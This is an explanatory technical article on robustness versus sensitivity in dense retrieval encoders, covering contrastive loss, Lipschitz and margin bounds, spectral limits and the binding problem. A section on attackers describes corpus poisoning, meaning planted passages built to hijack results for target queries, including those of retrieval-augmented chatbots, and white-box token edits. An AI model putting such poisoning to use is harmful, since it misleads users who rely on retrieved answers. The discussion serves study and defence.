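# Robustness and sensitivity in retrieval embeddings: why a model that tells inputs apart can be attacked

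## How retrieval by embeddings works and where the conflict lies

Dense retrieval is a search method in which a neural network, the encoder, turns each query and document into a vector (a list of numbers). The system then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Web search, question answering, recommendation and chatbots that look up documents before they reply all use it.

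Older search engines match words. The usual formula, BM25, gives a document a high score when it contains the query's words, especially rare ones, so it fails when the query and document use different words for the same thing. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage that answers it names the actor who played the villain Sauron but does not contain the words "bad guy". A dense retriever can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together and find the passage.

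To tell texts apart, the encoder has to respond to their content, so whoever writes a text has some control over its vector. An attacker can keep adjusting the wording until the vector misrepresents the content. It is hard to establish how much of the sensitivity that attackers exploit is also needed for search.

### From text to ranking

An encoder reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token. A pooling step reduces these to a single vector, the embedding. Encoders built on BERT, an earlier language model, use either the vector of a special marker token or the average of all the token vectors. Those built on current large language models mostly use the last token's vector, as Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. The embedding has 768 numbers in the system of Karpukhin and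 colleagues and 4,096 in the largest model that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Qwen3 Embedding*.

Most systems scale the embedding to length one, which puts every text on the surface of a sphere. The similarity of a query *q* and a document *d* is then the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. With *E* for the encoder, that is the dot product:

$$s(q,d) = E(q)\cdot E(d)$$

The similarity score *s* of two embeddings of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It runs from −1 to 1, and the squared distance between the two points equals 2 − 2*s*, so ranking by highest similarity gives the same order as ranking by shortest distance.

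The system encodes all documents in advance and stores the embeddings in an index; Karpukhin and colleagues indexed 21 million passages of Wikipedia. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query and searches the index for the *k* nearest documents. Many systems then pass this short list to a slower model, a re-ranker, which processes the query and each document together. Encoding documents in advance makes the method fast, but it also means that the encoder fixes each document's position from its text alone, before any query arrives.

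Take embeddings with two coordinates and the query "can dogs eat grapes", which the encoder places at (0.8, 0.6). The collection holds three documents.

| Document | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Grapes are toxic to dogs" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| B: "Dogs can eat carrots" | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| C: "The museum opens at nine" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

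The system returns A, then B, then C. The margin, the difference in score between the document that should come first and the next best match, is 0.16. A rewording that turns the query's embedding a little more than ten degrees towards B is enough to put B first. A new document with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would score 1 and rank above A, whatever its text.

### How training places the embeddings

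Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart. Each training example consists of a query *q*, one matching document *d*⁺ and a number *N* of documents that do not match. The usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(q,d_i^-)/\tau}}$$

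The fraction is the matching document's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. Lowering the temperature τ makes small differences in similarity count for more. In the example above, with A as the match and τ = 1, A's share is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. At τ = 0.1, the same similarities give A a share of 0.83 and a loss of 0.18.

Training also pushes each non-matching document away in proportion to its share. At τ = 0.1 document B has 0.17 of the total and the museum notice less than a ten-thousandth, so B receives nearly all of the push. This is why developers look for "hard negatives", non-matching documents that resemble the right one. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, trace how the choice moved from both random documents and the matches of other queries in the same training batch to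 documents that the model confuses with the answer. But a collection contains many good answers that nobody has labelled, and when one of these is used as a negative, training pushes a true match away. Such a document is called a false negative. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by leaving a supposed non-match out of the sum when its similarity exceeds the labelled match's by more than 0.1.

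The loss has changed little since 2020. *Giga-Embeddings* (August 2026) describes a model family trained with the same formula over cosine similarities, with a fixed group of eight candidates per query in the later stages.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of non-matching examples grows without limit, this loss separates into two terms. The first is minimized when the two members of every matching pair have the same embedding. The second is minimized when embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere, provided that an encoder with this property exists. The same loss therefore trains the encoder to place some pairs of texts together and to spread others apart, depending on which pairs the labeller marked as matches.

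### Sensitivity, invariance and the encoder that does nothing

Sensitivity is how far the embedding moves when the input changes, and invariance is the embedding staying in or near the same place. Which is desirable depends on what changed. "Grapes are toxic to dogs" and "Grapes are poisonous to dogs" should have almost the same embedding. A near-miss, such as "Grapes are not toxic to dogs", shares almost all its words with the original but means something different, so its embedding should be farther away.

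Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a preprint from the company Ascendr, turns this into a definition. For a text *x*, one draws up a list of edits that preserve its meaning and a list of edits that change it. With *x′* for an edited version, one then measures

$$R_{\text{inv}}(x) = \max_{\text{same meaning}} \lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert, \qquad R_{\text{sig}}(x) = \min_{\text{new meaning}} \lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert$$

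The encoder behaves well at *x* when the smallest move caused by a change of meaning is larger than the largest move caused by rewording. Koomullil compares the squares of these distances, which gives the same result. The measurement depends on how well the two lists are chosen. In an archive sorted by subject, for example, the sentence about toxic grapes and its denial should be close together.

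An adversarial example is an input built to make a model err. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the familiar, sensitivity-based kind, a small change flips the model's answer without changing the true category. In the invariance-based kind, a small change alters the true category, but the model's answer stays the same. The retrieval counterpart of an invariance-based example is a document that keeps its place in the ranking after an edit reverses its advice.

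Now suppose an encoder maps every text to the same vector. No rewording of a query or document can move anything, so no attacker can gain by it. Every similarity equals 1, all documents tie, and the order of results is arbitrary. The contrastive loss is stuck at log(*N* + 1), the value for blind guessing. In Koomullil's terms *R*<sub>inv</sub> is zero, which is perfect, and *R*<sub>sig</sub> is zero too, which makes the encoder useless. (Even its security has a gap: an attacker who floods the collection with documents will sometimes win the tie by luck.)

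This argument is sound but quite weak, because it rules out only an encoder with no sensitivity at all. An ideal encoder would give all texts with the same meaning one shared embedding and keep different meanings far apart. It would retrieve well, and nobody could move a text's embedding without changing the text's meaning. The constant encoder gives no reason to think such an encoder is impossible, only that it would have to be sensitive to meaning.

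### What an attacker can change

An attacker may alter the query, alter a document already in the collection, or add a new one.

Changes to the query mostly come from ordinary users. Li and colleagues treat misspellings, reordered words, synonyms and paraphrases as query-side variation, separately from hostile changes to documents. A person who garbles a query usually affects only their own search. Query changes become a threat when software builds the query from text that an outsider wrote.

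Altering an existing document is a long-standing practice in search-engine optimisation. For example, a shop might rewrite its product page to rank higher for a popular query. The page still has to work for human readers, which limits what the shop can change.

An attacker who adds a document is free from that limit, because the new text has no original whose meaning it must keep. The attacker can start from any text, so a bound on how far small edits can move an embedding offers little protection by itself. Because the encoder places documents without reference to a query, one added text can also lie near many queries at once. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, though usage varies. *Led to Mislead* (2026) reserves the term for attempts to degrade retrieval in general and distinguishes it from promoting one chosen document for one query. Li and colleagues use it for planted passages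 meant to hijack the results of target queries. In the wider sense, corpus poisoning means adding documents built so that the system returns them for queries they do not answer.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's parameters and can calculate which token replacements move the embedding towards a target. An attacker without the parameters (a black-box attack) must work from the system's outputs or build the text using another encoder, in which case it may not work on the system under attack.

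### How to measure retrieval and attack

Recall@*k* is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first *k* results, averaged over queries. It ignores their order within the list. The measure nDCG@10 takes order into account. With *r*<sub>i</sub> for the relevance grade of the document in position *i*, and *r*\*<sub>i</sub> for the grades in the best possible order,

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} r^*_i/\log_2(i+1)}$$

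A score of 1 means a perfect top ten. Some versions put 2<sup>r</sup> − 1 in place of *r*, which gives highly relevant documents more weight. In the grape example, with A as the only relevant document, nDCG@10 is 1. If a planted document pushes A into second place, the score drops to 1/log₂3, about 0.63, while Recall@3 stays at 1.

Unlike the two measures above, attack success rate shows whether planted passages reach the top results. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) defines the top-*k* rate as the percentage of queries for which at least one planted passage reaches the top *k*. The rate rises with *k* and with the number of planted passages, and it depends on whether the test queries are new or the ones the attacker worked on, so rates measured under different settings are not comparable. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) also reports a success rate for ordinary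 use, which measures how often the system returns at least one correct document. A measure of this kind is necessary because a retriever can keep planted documents out by returning nothing useful.

Definitions of robustness can hide the same problem. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a model robust when its ranking scores on ordinary test data and on disturbed data differ by no more than a chosen threshold. The constant encoder passes because it scores about equally badly on both. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, measures robustness by the score on the disturbed data itself, so the constant encoder fails.

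### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of this subject often run together three claims:

- Retrieval requires some sensitivity.
- Attackers use the same sensitivity that retrieval requires.
- In trained models, a gain in robustness costs clean performance, meaning retrieval quality when nobody is attacking.

Any of these could hold without the next.

Retrieval provably requires some sensitivity, because an encoder that maps every input to the same embedding cannot distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A stronger theorem would quantify the sensitivity needed. Given a required margin and two similar inputs that need different results, it would give a lower bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the embedding to change in the input. Experiments on trained models can show whether the theorem's assumptions fit real text, but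 they cannot disprove the theorem.

A successful attack may exploit the same sensitivity that retrieval requires. It may instead exploit reactions that search has no use for, such as an encoder's reaction to strings of jumbled tokens that no author would write. In that case, training could remove the reaction and leave retrieval intact. An attack's success fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires suppressing the reactions that the attack relies on and checking whether the encoder still distinguishes real documents.

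Testing whether greater robustness lowers clean performance requires measuring the same model with and without a defence, on the same queries, using nDCG@10 on the untouched collection and attack success rate on the poisoned one. Comparing different models gives weaker evidence because they also differ in size and training data. Even a consistent drop in clean performance could come from a clumsy training method rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Conversely, a model that improves on both measures may have started with more sensitivity than it needed, so its improvement would not refute the claim that retrieval requires some sensitivity. Liu and colleagues, in the paper on scaling, begin by describing the trade-off between robustness and effectiveness as known. However, their definition of robustness includes performance on unfamiliar kinds of data as well as under attack, and improving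 one may reduce effectiveness even if improving the other does not.

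## What mathematics says about any robust encoder

The constant encoder fails because it has no sensitivity. The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, implies a minimum sensitivity for every useful encoder, whatever its design or training.

### The movement that separation forces

Suppose that *n* single-word edits lead from one text to another, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one word. The edits produce a chain of texts *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>, and the encoder gives each of them an embedding. If the embeddings of the two end texts lie a distance *D* apart, then

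$$D = \lVert E(x_n)-E(x_0)\rVert \le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert E(x_i)-E(x_{i-1})\rVert$$

If all *n* terms on the right were smaller than *D*/*n*, they would add up to less than *D*. So at least one edit in the chain moves the embedding by *D*/*n* or more.

Two texts whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.5 are at a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so *D* = 1. If 20 edits lead from one text to the other, at least one edit moves the embedding by 0.05 or more. A move of 0.05 is small, because the texts before and after it still have a cosine of about 0.999, and any document's similarity to one is within 0.05 of its similarity to the other.

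The same arithmetic also limits an attacker. If no single-word edit moves the embedding by more than 0.05, moving it by 1 takes at least 20 edits. This makes an attack harder for someone who edits an existing page, but not for someone who adds a new document.

The argument does not show which edit causes the large step, and that edit may be one that should move the embedding. Between "Grapes are toxic to dogs" and a text about something else, the large step might come when "toxic" becomes "safe". An ideal encoder would keep the embedding fixed through every harmless edit and cover the whole distance in the few edits that change the meaning. The large step is therefore not a weakness in itself. It may also occur at a half-edited text that nobody would write.

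For near-misses, *n* is 1, so a single edit has to cover all of *D*. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe the "hunting" behavior of domestic cats, with "hunting" changed to "sleeping". If an encoder places the two requests at a cosine of 0.5, changing that one word moves the embedding by a distance of 1.

### The Lipschitz constant and the safe radius

As a formula, the Lipschitz constant of an encoder is

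$$L = \max_{x \ne x'} \frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert}{d(x,x')}$$

Here *d* is a distance between inputs. Images can be compared by subtracting pixel values, but texts of different lengths cannot be subtracted this way, so the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The distance used above counts words instead of characters. With either distance, *L* is the largest movement of the embedding that a single edit to any text can cause, because the average step in a chain of edits cannot exceed its largest step. The result above then becomes *L* ≥ *D*/*n*.

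A small *L* protects retrieval only if the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents are far enough apart. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) say an encoder has margin *m* if, for some threshold τ, every relevant document scores at least τ + *m* and every irrelevant one at most τ − *m*. They prove that any change to a query smaller than *m*/*L* leaves retrieval intact.

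The proof is short. Let the query change from *q* to *q′*, with *d*(*q*, *q′*) < *m*/*L*. By the definition of *L*, the embedding moves by less than *m*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths) then limits the change in any document's score:

$$|s(q',d)-s(q,d)| \le \lVert E(q')-E(q)\rVert \cdot \lVert E(d)\rVert < m$$

The last factor is 1, since embeddings have length one. A relevant document's score started at τ + *m* or higher and fell by less than *m*, so it stays above τ. An irrelevant document's score stays below τ for the same reason. The proof also works when a document changes instead of the query. If both change, the two movements add up, so each change has to stay below *m*/(2*L*).

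In the grape example, document A scored 0.96 and document B 0.80, so τ is 0.88 and *m* is 0.08. If no single-word edit moves the embedding by more than 0.05, then *m*/*L* = 1.6, and retrieval survives any one-word edit to the query. If *L* is 0.02, the radius is 4, and retrieval survives any three edits. The guarantee is conservative, because the query's embedding would have to move by about 0.18 before B overtook A. That movement lowers A's score by only 0.07 and raises B's by only 0.09.

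Combining the radius with the earlier argument gives a stricter limit. Suppose a query needs one document and must reject another that lies *n* edits away. Their scores differ by at least 2*m*, so their embeddings lie at least 2*m* apart, and

$$L \ge \frac{2m}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{m}{L} \le \frac{n}{2}$$

No encoder can have a safe radius larger than half the number of edits between two documents that a query must separate. If the radius were larger, some text halfway between the two documents would have to count as both relevant and irrelevant. For documents one word apart, the radius is at most half a word, so it does not cover even a one-word edit. A wider margin does not help, because it raises the minimum *L* in proportion.

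The number of relevant documents also limits the margin. Bangachev and colleagues consider a collection in which every group of *k* documents is the correct answer to some query. With the threshold at zero, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√*k*), however many dimensions the embedding has. This is roughly 0.1 for groups of 25 and 0.05 for groups of 100. At *L* = 0.05 per word, groups of 25 allow one safe edit and groups of 100 allow none. Other thresholds change the margin by at most a constant factor. Real collections need far fewer combinations, so they may permit wider margins.

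Using *m*/*L* requires knowing *L*, which is hard to compute for a neural network. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives an upper bound on *L* for convolutional text classifiers, which process a text through small sliding windows. The method bounds the constant of each layer and multiplies the bounds. Dividing the winning category's lead by this product and rounding down gives a number of character edits that cannot change the answer.

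On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, their classifier had a verified accuracy of 38.80% at one character edit and 13.93% at two. Verified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier sorts correctly and for which the calculation proves that no edits within that limit change the answer. Attackers would not necessarily succeed on the rest, because multiplying the layers' worst cases can greatly overstate *L*. Even so, two character edits are a very small change. The calculation also does not cover retrieval encoders, which are transformers, a different and usually much larger type of network.

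### How the shape of a collection limits robustness

The number of edits between two documents describes only that pair. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) study which robust features a whole dataset allows. A feature here is a rule that gives each data point one number, and they look for features that resist perturbation but still vary across the data. To exclude constant functions and fix the amount of variation, they require the numbers for the *n* points to average zero and their squares to add up to 1. A feature is (ε, δ)-robust on a dataset if, after every point moves by up to ε, the old and new lists of *n* numbers are at most δ apart.

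Their construction starts from a graph with one node for each data point and a link between any two points that lie within a threshold distance *T*. They then choose the numbers *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>n</sub> that solve

$$\min_v \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (v_i-v_j)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i = 0,\ \ \sum_i v_i^2 = 1$$

The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are linked and how many links each has. The minimum value is the second eigenvalue, λ<sub>2</sub>. The first eigenvector is constant, so the requirement that the numbers average zero excludes it. Linked points receive similar numbers. Robustness requires this because a small perturbation can move a point to its neighbour's position.

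Consider two clusters of equal size, where points in the same cluster lie at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters at least 10ε apart. With *T* = 6ε, links exist only inside the clusters. The feature assigns 1/√*n* to points in one cluster and −1/√*n* to points in the other. Moving every point by ε changes the distance between any two by at most 2ε, so distances inside a cluster stay within 6ε and distances between clusters stay at 8ε or more. The links therefore stay the same, and so does the feature.

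Garg and colleagues also prove a limit on every feature that varies, however anyone builds it. Two points within ε of each other can swap places under a permitted perturbation, and their numbers then swap too. The disturbance is therefore at least as large as the difference between the numbers. They sort all the links into groups in which no point appears twice, apply this to each group and add up. Their proof yields

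$$\delta \ge \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2}{d+1}}$$

where λ<sub>2</sub> belongs to the graph with threshold ε and *d* is the largest number of links at any point. From this they show that the eigenvector feature is close to the best available, provided that *d* is small and the third eigenvalue is well above the second. If that feature is fragile under those conditions, every other varying feature is fragile too.

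The bound is strictest when all points lie within ε of one another. Then λ<sub>2</sub> = *n* and *d* + 1 = *n*, so δ is at least 1, which is as large as the feature's entire variation. The bound is much weaker for a chain of near-duplicates, such as 100 successive drafts of a contract, each one edit away from the next. If ε is one edit, only neighbouring drafts are linked, λ<sub>2</sub> is about 0.001 and *d* is 2, so the bound on δ is only 0.018. A feature that increases slowly from the first draft to the last can therefore be quite robust.

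The chain does rule out a clean division. A feature can jump between two clusters because no points lie in the gap to be disturbed. But a feature that separates drafts 1–50 from drafts 51–100 has to jump between two drafts that differ by one edit, and a search for the drafts that contain a clause added in draft 51 needs this jump. The slowly climbing feature gives drafts 50 and 51 almost the same number, so it satisfies Garg and colleagues' condition but fails the search. Retrieval needs margins in particular places, which is a stronger requirement than variation along the chain.

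Garg and colleagues describe their lower bound as mainly of theoretical interest, because in many practical settings the graph would have useful structure only with an extremely large dataset. They also note that a robust feature may not carry information about the task. In their test on 45 pairs of handwritten digits, the eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.52 with the errors of adversarially trained networks, after they left out one outlier. This suggests a real but fairly loose connection between a dataset's shape and its robustness.

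### Why image classes permit robustness

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is not inherent. They call a dataset *r*-separated if any two examples from different classes lie at least 2*r* apart. For such data, they prove that some classifier labels every example correctly, even after any change of size up to *r*.

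Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class, divides it by *r* and picks the class with the smallest value. An image of a dog has the value 0 for "dog" and at least 2 for every other class. Changing the image by up to *r* changes each value by at most 1. The value for "dog" is still at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so the answer stays the same, except for a possible tie when the change is exactly *r*. This is the *m*/*L* calculation again, with the threshold at 1, a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1/*r*.

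To show that real images meet this condition, they measured the distances between images in four datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
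| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every case the distance is more than twice the size of the attack, as the theorem requires. The SVHN distance holds only after removing three of the 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a handful of duplicates and noisy images.

The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no way to train one. The construction needs the distance to every possible dog picture, and a training set contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods did much worse on new images than on training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. For data on two concentric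 spheres, Garg and colleagues' eigenvector features yield a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest sample, although earlier work had found it extremely hard to train ordinary networks to do the same.

### Whether the argument carries over to retrieval

Yang and colleagues' proof requires only a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it applies to text when distance is measured in edits. For a single query, the two classes are the relevant and the irrelevant documents. If every relevant document is at least ten word edits from every irrelevant one, some scoring rule withstands any five edits. If a relevant and an irrelevant document are only one edit apart, *r* is a half, the same limit as *n*/2 above.

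Yang and colleagues could treat the few conflicting duplicates as noise, but in a document collection, a user may need to tell apart texts that differ by one word, such as two versions of a dosage instruction. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) had a language model write wrong translations designed to resemble the right ones. Only 523 of the German translations (5.5%) and 324 of the French (3.4%) differed from the right one by a single word. Because these translations were written to confuse, the figures do not show how common such pairs are in ordinary collections.

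Retrieval also has no single set of classes. Each picture in an image dataset has one label, but each query divides the collection differently. The sentence about toxic grapes and its denial belong together in an archive sorted by subject, but a dog owner who wants an answer needs them separated. A guarantee for all queries depends on the closest pair of documents that any query separates, so adding queries can weaken the guarantee but cannot strengthen it.

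Where near-misses exist, a guarantee over word edits would do harm. An encoder that protected "the safe dose is 5 mg" against every one-word change would have to treat "the safe dose is 50 mg" the same way, which is an invariance-based adversarial example. The theorem would apply under a distance that counts a synonym as a tiny change and a new dosage as a large one, because documents that need different treatment would then be far apart. But that distance already contains the judgement about meaning that the encoder has to learn. Yang and colleagues' construction also has a separate output for each class. The equivalent for retrieval is one output per query, but a dense retriever has to serve every query from one stored vector per document.

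### Selective sensitivity

Koomullil's two lists of edits avoid the need to choose a distance. The selective gap compares the squares of the two movements defined earlier, *R*<sub>sig</sub> for the mildest change of meaning and *R*<sub>inv</sub> for the most disruptive rewording:

$$\Delta^2 = R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2$$

If the largest harmless movement is 0.2 and the smallest meaningful one is 0.5, the gap between their squares is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The gap is positive, so any meaningful change to that text moves its embedding farther than any harmless change does.

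The Cauchy–Schwarz step also shows that a rewording on the list cannot change any document's score by more than *R*<sub>inv</sub>, so a document that clears the cut-off by more than that stays in the results. The *n*/2 limit no longer applies, because a one-word change of dosage belongs on the other list and does not raise *R*<sub>inv</sub>. But the guarantee covers only the listed edits, and an attacker can use others. Adding an edit to either list never widens the gap.

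Koomullil measured the gap on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. For each question, a language model wrote 25 rewordings and 15 versions with a different meaning, and a panel of three other models checked them. The gap was positive for only 30% of questions with the commercial encoder text-embedding-3-large, and for 20% with the open model all-mpnet-base-v2.

The gap depended heavily on the type of edit. With the commercial encoder, it was positive for 97% of questions when the rewordings changed only surface details and the changes of meaning swapped one named entity for another. It was positive for 45% when the rewordings were free paraphrases and the changes of meaning altered a single attribute, such as a date. Koomullil made this breakdown after seeing the overall result, so further tests are needed to confirm the pattern.

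The measure is also harsh, because it compares the worst of 25 rewordings with the mildest of 15 changes of meaning. A single clumsy paraphrase can make the gap negative, so a negative gap on 70% of questions does not mean that encoders usually confuse rewordings with changes of meaning.

Other measurements nevertheless show the same weakness. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) replaced one word in a text with either a synonym or a random word, and two common methods of producing a single vector barely separated the two cases. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original. A negation gives 0.98, so the change that reversed the meaning moved the embedding less. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) tested CLIP, a family of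 models that embed images and captions together, and found that synonyms and paraphrases in the query left little overlap among the top results.

A language model's internal representations may still contain the information needed to tell paraphrases from changes of meaning. *Invariant Atoms* learned sets of directions in these representations and tested them on 210 pairs of texts in which both kinds of edit altered similar amounts of wording. On average, the directions still separated the two kinds. Entity swaps gave the weaker results there but were the easiest case in Koomullil's test, so the difficulty of an edit seems to depend on the representation as well as on the edit.

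Koomullil repeated the measurement on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens and found a positive gap for all of them with the commercial encoder and for 98% with the open one. The median gap with the commercial encoder was 0.39, so for at least half the paragraphs even the mildest change of meaning lowered the cosine to about 0.8 or less. Changing one word in a hundred would not normally move an embedding that far, so the edits to paragraphs were probably heavier than the edits to questions. If so, the result is weak evidence about long documents that differ by a word.

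Despite these wide gaps, rewording a paragraph changed the commercial encoder's top ten results in 63% of cases. The selective gap is measured only between a text and its own edited versions, whereas a ranking also depends on the scores of other documents, which may lie closer together than *R*<sub>inv</sub>.

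## What mathematics says about encoders that give each text one vector

Some near-misses contain the same words as the original. "A red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" differ only in which object has which colour. Researchers call this the binding problem, because the encoder has to bind each colour to its object. They have studied it mostly in models such as CLIP, where an image replaces the query and captions replace the documents.

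An encoder that gives each text one vector must place paraphrases close together and texts with different meanings farther apart. For example, "a blue dog and a red car" should have nearly the same embedding as "a red car and a blue dog", while "a red dog and a blue car" must lie farther away. All three captions contain the same words, so vocabulary alone can't determine which two should be close.

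### Why counting words is not enough

Suppose an encoder gives each important word its own direction and adds the directions up. With the coordinates in the order car, dog, red, blue, all three captions become (1, 1, 1, 1). This is correct for the paraphrase but wrong for the swapped caption, which has a different meaning.

For an image *I*, its true caption *c* and the swapped caption *c′*, the binding margin is the lead of the true caption:

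$$M = s(I,c) - s(I,c') = E(I)\cdot\big(E(c)-E(c')\big)$$

If the embedding depends only on which words occur, then *E*(*c*) = *E*(*c′*) and *M* = 0. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves this for every image encoder, number of dimensions and training method. The theorem also holds for text queries, because the proof uses only the dot product.

The failure disappears if the encoder adds up phrase vectors instead of word vectors. Let "red car", "blue dog", "blue car" and "red dog" each have their own coordinate, in that order. The true caption and its paraphrase both become (1, 1, 0, 0), the swapped caption becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), and the cosine between them is 0. In this small example, one vector per text can therefore match paraphrases and separate swapped captions, provided that the encoder works out which words belong together.

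Trained encoders take word order into account, but they seem to do it badly. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested sentence pairs from PAWS-X, a dataset of pairs that share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. Even after 49,000 training pairs, classifiers that worked from two separately computed embeddings were worse at judging whether two sentences matched in meaning than a model that processed both sentences together. This is evidence about existing models, and it is disputed whether geometry makes this weakness unavoidable for every model.

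### The case that the conditions are incompatible

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that geometry does force it, as long as each image and each caption gets one vector of length one and the score is a cosine. They imagine a perfect encoder that can put every vector wherever it likes, and they list what the positions would have to satisfy. For objects and colours, the main requirements are:

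- An image of two objects scores higher with the names of those objects than with the name of an absent one.
- Images of the same object in different colours are more similar to each other than to an image of another object.
- An image of a red car scores higher with the word "red" than an image of a blue car does.
- Images with the same objects and colours in different pairings do not have the same embedding.

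Their proof derives a contradiction in two steps. The requirements are only inequalities, which many positions can satisfy, so Kang and colleagues add the goal that an image's vector maximize its similarity to the objects present minus its similarity to all the others. They first show that the embedding of a two-object image must then point in the same direction as the sum of the two single-object embeddings. Next they make what they call a "strong assumption", that colouring any object red adds a multiple of the same "red" vector. Both images then become the sum of car, dog, red and blue, which violates the last requirement.

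Under that assumption, the encoder is again adding up words, so the collapse is expected. Kang and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the assumption by adding random noise to the vectors in a simulation, and the two images still had a cosine of about 1. But a cosine of about 1 can still meet their requirement, which is only that it be below 1. Random noise also carries no information about the pairing, so the simulation does not cover an encoder that reserves part of the vector for that information.

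Such an encoder can meet all four requirements. One example uses five perpendicular directions, for car, dog, red, blue and the pairing of colours with objects. Before scaling to length one, a red car is (1, 0, 0.3, 0, 0) and a blue car is (1, 0, 0, 0.3, 0). An image of a red car and a blue dog is (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5), and the image with swapped colours is (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, −0.5). Both two-object images have a cosine of 0.64 with "car" and 0 with an absent object that has its own perpendicular direction. The red car has a cosine of 0.92 with the blue car and 0 with a plain dog. The cosine with "red" is 0.29 for the red car and 0 for the blue car. The two pairings have a cosine of 0.79 with each other. The requirements on objects and colours are therefore consistent, and the contradiction comes from the two added steps.

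Kang and colleagues make similar arguments about positions ("left of", "to the left") and negation. Their negation argument assumes that a text must be less similar to its own negation than to any other text, which is often unsuitable for search. For example, "Grapes are toxic to dogs" would have to be closer to a museum's opening hours than to "Grapes are not toxic to dogs".

They conclude from their proof that retraining or fine-tuning CLIP cannot fix the problem, a prediction that training experiments can test. Their remedy keeps many vectors, compares every piece of the caption with every patch of the image, and uses a small network to score the resulting grid. On a test of colour pairing with computer-generated shapes, this raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The small network was also trained on examples with swapped captions, which may explain part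 of the gain, although fine-tuning CLIP on such examples did not help in their spatial tests.

### The case that they can be satisfied

Lo also assumes a perfect encoder with free choice of positions, but states the requirements differently. For each image, its own caption must score higher than every caption of a different scene by at least some margin, and the name of every object present must score higher than the name of every object absent. Lo shows that with *N* dimensions and at least *N* + 2 object names, these requirements can be met exactly when scenes contain no more than *N*/2 objects. For a CLIP model with 512 dimensions, that allows up to 256 objects in a picture.

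Much of the construction consists of placing each image at the same point as its own caption and different captions at different points, so the right caption scores 1 and every other caption scores less. The limit of *N*/2 comes from ranking the object names, and Lo credits it to earlier published work. It is one of several limits on how many combinations a fixed number of dimensions can represent, and adding dimensions relaxes it. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) also discusses such limits.

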